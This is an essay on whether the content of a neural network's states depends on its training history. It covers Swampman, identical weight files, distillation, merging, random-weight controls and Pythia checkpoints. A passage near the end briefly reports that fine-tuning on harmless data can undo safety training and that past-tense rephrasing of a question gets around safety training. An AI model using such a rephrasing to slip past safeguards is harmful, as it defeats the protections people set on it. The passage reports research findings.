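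Removing part of a brain can mislead researchers if another part takes over its work, so Richmond looks for something that might replace Swampman's missing history. Richmond finds nothing plausible, partly because the laboratories don't know whom they are studying. But that ignorance might be the replacement, because both groups presumably assume their subject is an ordinary human and so already have an idea of what eyes and memories are supposed to do. If Swampman had a blocked artery, they would report heart disease. A group that knew the truth could predict his movements just as well, but it would need another source for its standard of error. Richmond's argument is strong against the claim that history explains how a system works, but weaker against the claim that history determines when the system is wrong.

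### Optimised by a process, or just optimised

People who like the general idea of teleosemantics but not its dependence on the past can distinguish two senses of "optimised". A thing may be optimised by a process, such as evolution or gradient descent, or it may have an optimised structure, meaning that we can predict a lot about it by assuming it does well at some task. Swampman has an optimised structure, although no process optimised him.

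If content requires a process of optimisation, Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing, though his brain might soon adjust them to his surroundings. If an optimised structure is enough, meaning can arise by accident. For example, drifting dust may briefly form the marks "1+1=2". Hardly any dust looks like a correct sum, and someone who assumed that this patch did would predict its shape very well, so on this view the dust would mean that one plus one is two.

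Requiring a producer and a consumer would exclude the dust, because nothing makes the marks in response to a sum or acts on them. Swampman would still qualify, because his eyes, brain and hands work together as Davidson's did. This repair is reasonable, but it produces a causal-role theory and leaves open which task the structure is optimised for.

### Two identical files

Suppose two networks have the same design and the files that hold their weights are identical, bit for bit. A present-moment test takes the weights w, some inputs X, their labels Y and a goodness measure G, and gives a verdict:

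verdict = T(w, X, Y, G)

The network's past isn't in the formula. If the researcher uses the same inputs, labels and goodness measure for both files, and trains any probes in the same way, then w_A = w_B guarantees that

T(w_A, X, Y, G) = T(w_B, X, Y, G)

If history can affect content even when nothing in the present differs, two such files could have different contents, and the test would then be wrong about at least one of them. Better probes or more precise interventions wouldn't help.

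Ordinary training can produce two networks with identical weights but different histories, without a freak event like the lightning strike that creates Swampman. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 statements, the true ones are exactly those that most people say. One team pays fact-checkers to look up each statement and label it TRUE or FALSE. Another team never checks the facts and labels a statement TRUE if a survey shows that most people say it. The two lists of labels are the same. If each team then trains a network of the same design from the same initial weights, on the same kind of machine, with the statements in the same order, the resulting weight files will be identical.

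Afterwards someone gives both networks the Einstein story, which wasn't among the 1,000 statements, and the activations in both fall on the TRUE side. To decide whether this is an error, a follower of Millikan could ask why the later layers' responses succeeded during training. Answering TRUE succeeded in the fact-checkers' network because the statement was true, and in the survey network because people said it. The fact-checkers' network would therefore be wrong about Einstein and the survey network would be right about what people say, a difference that no present-moment test can detect.

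Some historical theorists wouldn't distinguish between the two networks. If "selected for" depends only on the updates, the two runs are the same, and neither network's history determines which of the two contents it represents. The disagreement is over whether a training history includes the reason someone chose the label.

A researcher could get different verdicts about the two networks by scoring one for true answers and the other for common ones. But the only reason to score them differently is what happened during training, so the goodness measure would depend on the past.

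If Richmond's blind trial were run on these networks, two laboratories with the same file could predict every output equally well. Knowing which team trained which network would help predict how that team would label the Einstein story, but that is a fact about the team. Someone persuaded by Richmond will say that the networks have the same content and that the historical theory is false. The identical files can't settle who is right, but they do show that nobody can both define content by present-moment tests and hold that it depends on history.

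### What a working network is evidence of

A defender of the historical theory can still treat the tests as evidence, because weights that work don't turn up by chance. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is a string of 112 billion bits, so the chance of producing that particular string by tossing coins is one in 2 to the power of 112 billion. Many other strings would work about as well, but too few to make luck a serious explanation.

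Dennett reasons similarly about a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. Logically, such a table could come from anywhere, but in our world someone intelligent must have worked out the replies.

So a researcher who finds a working language model can be nearly certain that somebody trained it. That is a long way from knowing that training selected one of its states for tracking truth. Let R be the claim that there was some training, and S the claim that training selected this state for carrying this information. S can't be true unless R is, so

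P(S | pass) = P(R | pass) × P(S | R, pass)

If the first factor is 99.99% and the second is 50%, their product is 49.995%. Certainty that someone trained the network would raise it only to 50%.

The two teams' networks show that passing a test may provide little evidence about the second factor. Both networks pass the same tests. If a researcher has one of the files but doesn't know which team it came from, a pass doesn't change the odds of "selected for truth" against "selected for common assertion". A trained network may also carry information that training never favoured, such as information about a statement's length. If networks with random weights pass a test about as often as trained ones, a pass isn't even evidence of training.

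We can also use a known past to infer facts about the present. Papineau imagines a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. If you knew only that it was some use for spinning cotton, learning that it was built as a bicycle would explain its quirks, though you would learn nothing more about its physical powers from its past if you already knew them all. Researchers can read every number in a network's weights and still understand little of what the numbers do, so a training record can be useful even to someone who thinks content depends only on the present.

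### Copied, distilled, merged and edited networks

Developers routinely make networks whose weights did not come from an ordinary training run. On a causal-role theory, what a state represents depends only on what it now does for later layers, so the network's origin makes no difference. The modal theory adds that this effect must be helpful. What a state represents depends on what further training would do under the forward-looking theory, and on how the network came about under historical theories.

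Copied networks are the easiest case for historical theories. A downloaded copy of a model was never itself trained, but natural selection never acted on a newborn baby's heart either, and the heart still has its function. Papineau points out that all copies of *Moby Dick* share their features because they come from one original. A copied file resembles its source for the same reason, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson only by chance. So on a historical theory, a copy can have the content of the original, while a file that has the same bits by chance has no content. Dretske's later view is harder to apply, because he thought that content that explains behaviour must come from learning, and the copy itself learned nothing. To attribute such content to the copy, he would have to count the original's learning as the copy's own.

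In distillation, developers train a network, usually a smaller one, to give the same probabilities as an existing network. They call the new network the student and the existing one the teacher. In the toy network with two weights, the teacher's probability t replaces the label:

u_new = u − η (p − t) v s

Suppose the teacher gives the Einstein story a 90% probability of being TRUE and the student gives it 50%. Then p − t is −0.4, and the update moves the student towards the teacher's mistake. The student has its own training history, but during distillation the facts affect it only through the teacher's answers.

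The description "what the teacher would answer" therefore fits every update, including any where the teacher is wrong and "true" does not fit. If the updates alone determine what training selected for, the student's state has the function of tracking the teacher. Someone who thinks it tracks truth could say that distillation passes on the teacher's functions, as copying does. But copying a file reproduces every activation, whereas this kind of distillation rewards only matching outputs. The student might reach the same answers by different means, and then it would have no state that corresponds to the teacher's truth direction.

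Merging combines two trained networks, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. This can fail badly. Suppose one version of the toy network has u = v = 1 and another has u = v = −1. Both give the correct answer, since v · u · s = s for any signal s, but their average has u = v = 0 and doesn't respond to the signal. Developers usually merge models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, which makes such failures less likely. Averaging weights that are closer together, such as (u, v) = (1, 2) and (2, 1), gives (1.5, 1.5), which multiplies the signal by 2.25 instead of the original 2.

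Averaging two models' weights produces a combination that no training update produced, but the merged model works because of how the originals were trained. A child also has a combination of genes that selection has never tried, and nobody concludes that the child's heart has no function. A merged state could likewise inherit a function if the original states shared one. But if fine-tuning selected one model's direction for tracking truth and the other's for tracking common assertion, it is unclear what function their average has. A present-moment test could still show how the average responds to false claims that many people repeat.

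Developers can also edit a few weights directly, for instance so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If training gave the surrounding mechanism the function of tracking where things are, the edited state is an error, even though it does what the editor wanted. An edit that corrects the Einstein story is more puzzling, because training never favoured the corrected state. Its function would have to come from the mechanism the editor adjusted or from the editor.

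### Functions from a designer

Papineau discusses a silicon implant designed by a technician to replace a damaged part of someone's brain. He says the implant has a selectional history of a sort, because it results from the technician's beliefs and desires, which have such histories themselves. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whose objection he was answering, had anticipated this reply with a variant of the case. In Papineau's simplified version, an identical implant forms by chance overnight and surgeons fit it by mistake. A patient who regained lost beliefs this way would be unlikely to complain about the implant's origins.

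A transformer compiled from a program depends even more on its designer. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and researchers have written compilers that turn a short program directly into a transformer's weights, without training data or a loss to reduce. The program might check whether the brackets in a text match, and keep the number of open brackets in one activation. That activation could pass Harding's tests, because it carries information about the number, later layers use it, and if a fault made it wrong, correcting it would correct the answer.

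If only selection and learning can create functions, this activation represents nothing. That is hard to accept, since we understand it far better than anything in a trained language model. Shea lets a designer's purpose replace selection, so his theory can count the activation as representing the number of open brackets. Larry Wright's analysis of function also covers artefacts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because it requires only that a thing has an effect and is there because of that effect. The activation meets both requirements, since it keeps count of the open brackets and is there because it does so.

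A programmer's intentions already have content, so they raise the same worry about circularity as human ratings do. The same answer is available, because the bracket counter can get its content from the programmer.

A designer's intention also provides a standard of error. If a programmer wanted the network to ignore brackets inside quotation marks but forgot to write that into the program, its count will sometimes be wrong. If another programmer wanted to count every bracket and compiled the same weights, that network's count would be right. Compiled networks can therefore form pairs like the two teams' files, and no test of the weights would show which programmer had made the mistake.

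Papineau said that actual counterexamples would threaten his theory. Compiled networks may not be counterexamples, since his remark about the implant suggests that he would count their design as a history. If he didn't, he could still treat them as exceptions, like heavy water, as long as they remain few and small.

Design is much less help with the truth direction. The programmer planned the activation that counts brackets, but the developers of a language model plan only what the model as a whole should do. They may want it to give true answers without knowing that training will produce a truth direction, or which activations will contain it. Their intention can give the model a function, but it doesn't give that direction the function of tracking truth.

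## Running the tests on untrained networks

A newly created network has random weights that training has not yet changed. On a historical theory, none of its states has a function, so a test that it passes can't be detecting what training selected. Researchers who treat a pass as evidence can use such networks to measure how often unselected states pass. Those who treat the test as a definition must either accept that the random network's states have content or explain what is wrong with the test without mentioning training.

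A network with random weights still has plenty of structure. People designed its layers and chose its tokens, and the researcher usually fits a probe to its activations. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of people's neural responses, uses random-weight models to test whether training contributes anything beyond the architecture, the tokens and the fitted readout.

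### Information in random activations

An older control keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials and also on their skill. To measure how much a probe simply memorises, they gave each distinct word a random label, so that "cat", for example, might count as an adverb every time it occurs. The probe's selectivity is

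selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

A low selectivity score can come from the activations rather than from a flaw in the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. Some of its accuracy on random labels probably comes from information in the activations about which word is present, which lets the probe look up that word's random label.

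A control also has to block the shortcut that a particular probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. For its controls, the paper therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

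Randomising the weights instead of the labels produced a more surprising result, reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units. Researchers hope that each unit will match one recognisable feature. In the main experiments, the autoencoders had 64 times as many units as the layer had activations, but only 32 units could be active at once. A language model used text that activated a unit to explain what the unit responds to. It then tried to use the explanation to pick out the tokens that activate the unit.

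Heap and colleagues ran the tests on trained and random versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In the largest model, the scores for the two versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. When Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced every token's input with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance. For the larger models, the scores seem to have depended more on a token producing the same input each time than on training.

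The trained and random networks did differ in the range of tokens that activated each unit. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. In random networks, units in every layer mostly responded to one token or a few. "Responds to the word 'bank'" is an accurate explanation of a unit like that. The activations carry that information, so the score is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that training put the information there.

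Only one of the three random versions that Heap and colleagues tested was free of training history. It used the weights saved before the first update. For the other two, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these also kept the trained token representations. On some measures, the version without training history resembled the trained network less than the other two did. It is the suitable control for tests that need to exclude selection history.

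### Tests that random networks fail

Some tests distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the activations of three language models, then repeated the search on random versions of them. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) made the same comparison for REVE and BIOT, two networks that read recordings of electrical activity in the brain. In the table, chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

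| Network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 |
| REVE, on one diagnosis | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| BIOT, on another diagnosis | 0.836 | 0.835 |

Random weights match BIOT's score of 0.836, so the score alone is not evidence of success. The same kind of test can show a wide gap between trained and random weights for one network and a tie for another, so researchers have to run the control each time.

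For the language models, *The Signs Were Always There* counted a feature as found if it scored at least 0.75. None of the 175 candidates reached that score in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The random models' scores are above chance because similar words start with similar inputs, and some of that similarity survives the random layers.

A test's scoring method can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a case where a random model scored higher than a trained one at removing information from a probe. Each model was scored relative to how well its own probes did before the removal, and the random model's probes started much lower.

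Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder while keeping the trained network. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random directions matched trained autoencoders at producing interpretable features, at probing and at changing a model's output. This control doesn't test whether training built the features, but it suggests that a good score doesn't necessarily mean the autoencoder has found the particular directions that the network uses.

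### Swapping part of a state

A random network can carry information without doing anything useful with it, so a test of whether the network uses that information might exclude it. Many such tests use interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses texts in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to the other person, the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for predicting this word has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

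Suppose a second text has its first-named person as the giver. Copying the variable from that text into the algorithm's run on the mango text changes its answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". To do the same in a network, a researcher has to know which part of the activations corresponds to the variable. An alignment map, φ, supplies a guess by rewriting the activations as a new list of numbers. The researcher takes the mango text's list, replaces one part with the corresponding part of the other text's list, and converts the result back:

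h′ = φ⁻¹(part of φ(h_other), rest of φ(h_mango))

The later layers continue from h′. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If the accuracy is high enough, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning roughly that the network carries out the algorithm in a more complicated form.

Gradient descent finds the map by adjusting φ until the swaps give the predicted answers. The simplest maps pick out individual activations. In these experiments, linear maps rotate or reflect the space of activations. Non-linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues built from small reversible neural networks, can also bend it.

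With a sufficiently powerful non-linear map, accuracy on the names task was 100% in untrained Pythia models. The algorithm could also be fitted, though less accurately, to fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which can't do the task. Accuracy was over 80% in a much smaller network with random weights, where the task was to determine whether the lists in two pairs of number lists matched in both pairs or differed in both.

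### How a map can do the network's work

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. For an algorithm with one inner variable, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Different texts give different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if the weights can be any real numbers.
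2. One could list all possible texts, although the list would never end. There are far more real numbers than texts, so φ can rewrite the activations so that every number in the new list identifies the text by itself, like a serial number.
3. Whatever the algorithm's variable is, its value can be worked out from the text, and so from any of these numbers.
4. A swap puts one text's serial number among another's. No text produces this mixture on its own, but it contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
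5. For each possible answer, there are endlessly many unused activations from which the later layers would produce it. The reverse map φ⁻¹ can send each mixture to one that gives the right answer.

The network then gives the algorithm's answer after every swap. For algorithms with more variables, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. The map works like an enormous lookup table, and the network only has to distinguish between texts and be able to produce each answer.

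The theorem assumes that the network already solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained Pythia models. The experiments show, however, that a similar result is possible without that assumption. If anything in those experiments had a history of selection for tracking who gave the mango, it was the map, because gradient descent had adjusted the map to make the swaps work.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn in practice. One proposed algorithm for the matching task copies the first list of numbers. For this algorithm, the non-linear map got over 99% of its training examples right when it had 1,000 of them, but never more than 55% when it had 1,280,000. On the names task, maps trained with one set of names did badly with another. Requiring a map to work on new names is therefore a useful check, and it can be done without knowing how the network was trained. However,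 the researcher has to decide which inputs count as new in the relevant way.

### A pathway that normally does nothing

Limiting φ to linear maps blocks the lookup table. It leaves a different problem, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated with a tiny network. An input x produces three activations, and the output y depends on two of them:

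(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network uses h₃ to compute its output. The first activation carries x but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, although it could affect the output if it changed.

Suppose we take a run with x = 1 and swap in the value from a run with x = −1, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The runs differ by −2 in h₁ and by nothing in h₂. Moving along the halfway direction spreads this difference over both, so each falls by 1. The activations become (0, −1, 1) and the output is −1, the same as for an input of −1. The swap produces this output by using information from h₁, which the network ignores, to change h₂, which normally does nothing. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network reads x from this direction.

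Swapping all of h₁ and h₂ gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model doing the names task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping along one misleading direction within a component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole component scored −8% on the same measure. *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state, so this comparison alone can't identify an illusion. Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and checking whether the swap still works. In the tiny network, the swap then fails because the remaining part is 0 in both runs.

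Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Their main point, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Parasite Features*, is that a swap isn't unfaithful merely because it changes something the later layers ignore. The tiny network shows why this is right. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₃ changes both to −1, as a real change of input would, and changing the ignored h₁ does no harm. But this doesn't justify using the swap that works through h₂ as a test of use. Such a test is supposed to show what the network does with information about x, and that swap shows what the network could be made to do with it.

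Checking whether an activation normally varies requires a set of normal inputs, but no training record. An activation that does nothing on one set of prompts may be important on another.

*Parasite Features* describes a version of the problem in which both directions can be active in ordinary use. Suppose we add to a language model an activation that is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and connect it to nothing. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that changing "man" to "woman" seems to change "is" to "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this absurd rule in Pythia-1b without adding anything to the model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also proved that such links can exist with rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

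Another example from the paper is easier to believe than the rule about women and plural verbs. When adding 27 and 64, people carry a one. The paper found a two-dimensional part of Llama 3.1 8B's activations that could control this carry. Replacing its value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 could change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet removing that part only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the part may have contributed a little. A model can also compensate for a removed part. Still, removing a part that could control the carry so well should have lowered accuracy more if the model relied on it to add.

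### Where training enters the repairs

There is a good reason, independent of history, to limit probes and maps to linear ones. A transformer's later layers begin by rescaling the activations, multiplying them by fixed weights and adding up the results, so the next step could easily perform a linear reading. But those layers also contain non-linear steps. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information has a non-linear form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, and a strict ban on non-linear probes and maps would miss a network that used it.

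Some arguments for linearity rely on training history. Sutter and colleagues mention one by Golechha and Dao, who think some language-model behaviours may have linear representations because of next-token prediction and a feature of the architecture. Anyone can inspect the architecture in the finished network, but their appeal to next-token prediction presumably concerns what training for that task favours.

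Limits on a probe's size, which Harding also recommends, raise a similar issue. A researcher could base the limit on what the later layers can compute, which is a fact about the present network, but in practice it would be easier to shrink the probe until random networks fail. That limit would depend on the researcher's judgement that random networks ought to fail. If the researcher thinks they ought to fail because they have no history, the test has the history condition built in, but it doesn't if the reason is that they can't do the task.

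That second reason suggests requiring the network to perform the task. This requirement concerns only present behaviour, and it excludes the untrained Pythia models. But it does not address the theorem, which already assumes a network that solves the task. It also needs a measure of good performance, which for the truth direction could reward either true answers or typical text.

Comparing a network's score with a random baseline shows how the score differs from what random weights typically produce, which is useful evidence about where the network's abilities came from. Of the proposed repairs, this is the easiest to mistake for a way of detecting history. But a set of random weights could in principle match a trained network's exactly, and would then pass every test the trained network passes. The comparison would also be odd as part of a definition of content, because whether a state had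 content would then depend on the scores of other networks.

### What a gap from random leaves open

The search for features had a false-alarm rate of 11 in 175 in the random Mistral. If a test with that rate passed 90% of selected states, and half of the states tested were selected, a pass would raise the probability that a state was selected from 50% to about 93%. This calculation assumes that unselected states in a trained network pass no more often than states in a random one. There is little reason to think so, because training can produce by-products that are far more orderly than anything in a random network.

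The false link between gender and verbs shows how this comparison can mislead. A random version of Pythia-1b might well fail that test, since it has never learned verb agreement and so lacks the verb direction that the link depends on. A researcher who saw a large gap between the random model and the trained one could then wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to use plural verbs for women.

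Even if training built a state for some purpose, the random control can't identify that purpose. In the invented example with 1,000 statements, one activation followed common assertion. A probe for common assertion could score 100% by reading that activation, and a probe for truth could score 95%. If both kinds of probe score 60% on random networks, the gaps of 40 and 35 points both look like clear evidence of learning.

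Testing more random networks wouldn't help a researcher decide whether a state represents truth or common assertion. The researcher would need to know how often states selected for representing truth would pass the tests, and how often states selected for representing common assertion would. A random network has neither kind of state.

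## What training checkpoints show about a feature's history

A network goes through many versions between its random starting weights and its finished form. Developers usually save some of these versions as checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at one moment in training. A researcher can run the same test on every checkpoint to see when the network first passes it.

Much of this research uses the Pythia models, which each have 154 public checkpoints, from the random weights at step 0 to the final weights at step 143,000. A step is one update to the weights.

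### Dating a feature

The simplest method is to fit a new probe at each checkpoint and see when its score rises. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, look for the pair of neighbouring checkpoints between which the score rises fastest, measured against the logarithm of training time. If those checkpoints are at steps t₁ and t₂, the date is

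t = √(t₁ · t₂)

A rise between steps 512 and 1,000 would therefore be dated to step 716. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) dates semantic concepts using sparse autoencoders instead of probes, and reports clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

Researchers have to refit the probe at each checkpoint because a feature's direction can change during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most features in a small Pythia model turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A probe fitted only to the finished network could therefore fail on an early checkpoint that already carried the information.

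*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a similar problem with the weights that turn a model's last activations into scores for the next token. An autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint did better, but they needed many more active units. They also had no common numbering, so nothing in them showed which feature at step 1,000 corresponded to which at step 100,000.

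### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Ge and colleagues solved the numbering problem with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that works on several networks at once. They gave it the activations that 32 Pythia checkpoints produced for the same token. It converts them into a single list of feature strengths, f(x), and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

f(x) = σ( Σ_θ E_θ a_θ(x) + b )

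â_θ(x) = D_θ f(x) + c_θ

Here θ is a checkpoint, a_θ(x) is its activations for token x, and â_θ(x) is the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. The crosscoder learns the matrices E_θ and D_θ and the constants b and c_θ, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each feature's column in D_θ gives its direction at that checkpoint. The column's length measures how strongly the feature is present, because training penalises length that doesn't help rebuild the activations.

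To check this measure, Ge and colleagues trained ordinary probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the column's length, so features with longer columns tended to be easier to read.

Most features belonged to one of two groups. Features in the first group existed in the random network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Those in the second began to form around step 1,000, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

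A feature can exist before the network uses it, and training can't have favoured it for a use that hadn't begun. Ge and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each feature contributed to particular tasks. In one task, a model has to ignore the singular "desk" to continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" formed later. Each of three features was the largest contributor at some point in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) similarly compares small groups of checkpoints, and measures both how far a feature belongs to each checkpoint and when it starts to matter for a task.

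In a crosscoder, two features count as the same if they are active on the same tokens. If a network component gradually switched from responding to one thing to responding to another, the crosscoder would show an old feature fading and a new one forming. This makes crosscoders useful for following a particular content through training, but poorly suited to following the components that have selected-effect functions.

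### When a truth direction forms

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network on a toy world in which each text makes two claims. The network learned the facts long before it separated true texts from false ones. When 99% of the texts were true, it memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches, and then gave those answers a probability near 100% even in false texts. A probe could not distinguish true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, when the network had trained on roughly a million examples. The separation appeared abruptly, at about the same time as the network began to give the memorised answers a lower probability in false texts, which reduced its loss on those texts.

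This order makes sense, since a network has to store the facts before it can detect that a claim contradicts them. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order when they trained small transformers on simple English sentences.

They also tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on ordinary text. Each input was a string of four factual statements, of which the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe could tell the two kinds of string apart. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

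| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Here the truth signal grew gradually as the model learned more facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this happened because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. The probe scores are also noisy. The random network scored well below chance, and the score dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering, so the table gives only a rough date for when the signal emerged.

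The correct completions of simple facts are usually also the common ones, so dating the signal doesn't date a representation of truth. Testing popular errors at each checkpoint would be more informative. If the Einstein story fell on the true side of the direction at step 20,000 and on the false side at step 143,000, the direction would have moved away from common assertion during training, though the dates wouldn't explain why.

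### Heads that change their role

An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers can follow a head through training by its place in the network, regardless of what it responds to.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Juana Torres" appears early in a text, the head makes "Torres" more likely after the next "Juana". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that such heads play a major role in models' general ability to learn from a prompt. Part of the evidence was that this ability improved as the heads formed.

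In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. After "hot, cold; big, small", such a head might carry a code for "give the opposite". In 12 models, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples in the prompt. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the researchers kept any induction heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads.

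Yin and Steinhardt then followed the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads become induction heads.

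Suppose training first strengthened one of these heads because it copied repeated sequences, and later kept it because it carried a code for the task. If the original selection determines its function, the head now malfunctions whenever it carries a task code without copying anything, just as a penguin's wing would malfunction whenever the penguin swam. Peter Godfrey-Smith avoids this result by proposing that only recent selection determines function. The head's function would then be to carry the code for the task, and it would make an error if it carried the code for "translate" after a list of opposites.

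It is hard to decide how recent the selection must be. The two scores changed gradually over more than 100,000 steps, so there may have been a long period when the same head did some of both jobs. Weight decay suggests a cutoff that isn't arbitrary. We could count selection as recent if it happened within the time an unused weight would take to shrink substantially, because a weight that is still large must have been useful during that time. At the rate in the earlier example, an unused weight falls to 37% of its size in 100,000 steps, so most of a Pythia run would count as recent.

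Yin and Steinhardt also consider two explanations of the change. Induction may be an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is more divided. A head could then gain a function without losing its first. The removal experiments count against the second explanation, since heads that never did much copying also matter a great deal. But those heads are also a problem for the first explanation, which doesn't account for their origin.

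Godfrey-Smith's view also brings historical theories closer to present-moment tests. A head usually contributes now what it contributed late in training, so testing the finished network gives better evidence of recent selection than of original selection. If only the last few updates counted, the historical theory would rarely disagree with a causal-role theory about a working network.

Some real networks contain leftover features, and theories of original and recent selection disagree about them. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe selective neurons, which respond to one class of output and once seemed a promising way to interpret networks. Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons damaged performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later traced them to early training.

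### From pre-training to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raises the same question about a truth direction that formed in pre-training. If only fine-tuning counts as recent, the direction's function depends on what raters rewarded. If late pre-training counts too, the direction may have two functions, which could imply different things about the Einstein story.

A direction's survival through fine-tuning is weak evidence that fine-tuning selected it. At the same rate of weight decay, an unused weight loses only about 1% of its size in 1,000 steps, so a short fine-tuning run could leave an unused direction almost unchanged. A researcher with checkpoints from fine-tuning could remove the direction at each one and measure the fine-tuning loss. If removing it raised the loss more at later checkpoints, fine-tuning was probably making the model rely more on the direction.

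Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often leaves earlier structure in place. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that social bias from pre-training persists through fine-tuning. They also cite studies in which further training on harmless data undid a model's safety training, or in which people got around safety training by putting a question in the past tense. But they also report that data from later in training influences a model's behaviour more. These general findings don't establish what happens to a truth direction during fine-tuning, and Ravfogel and colleagues followed theirs only through pre-training.

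### Just-so stories

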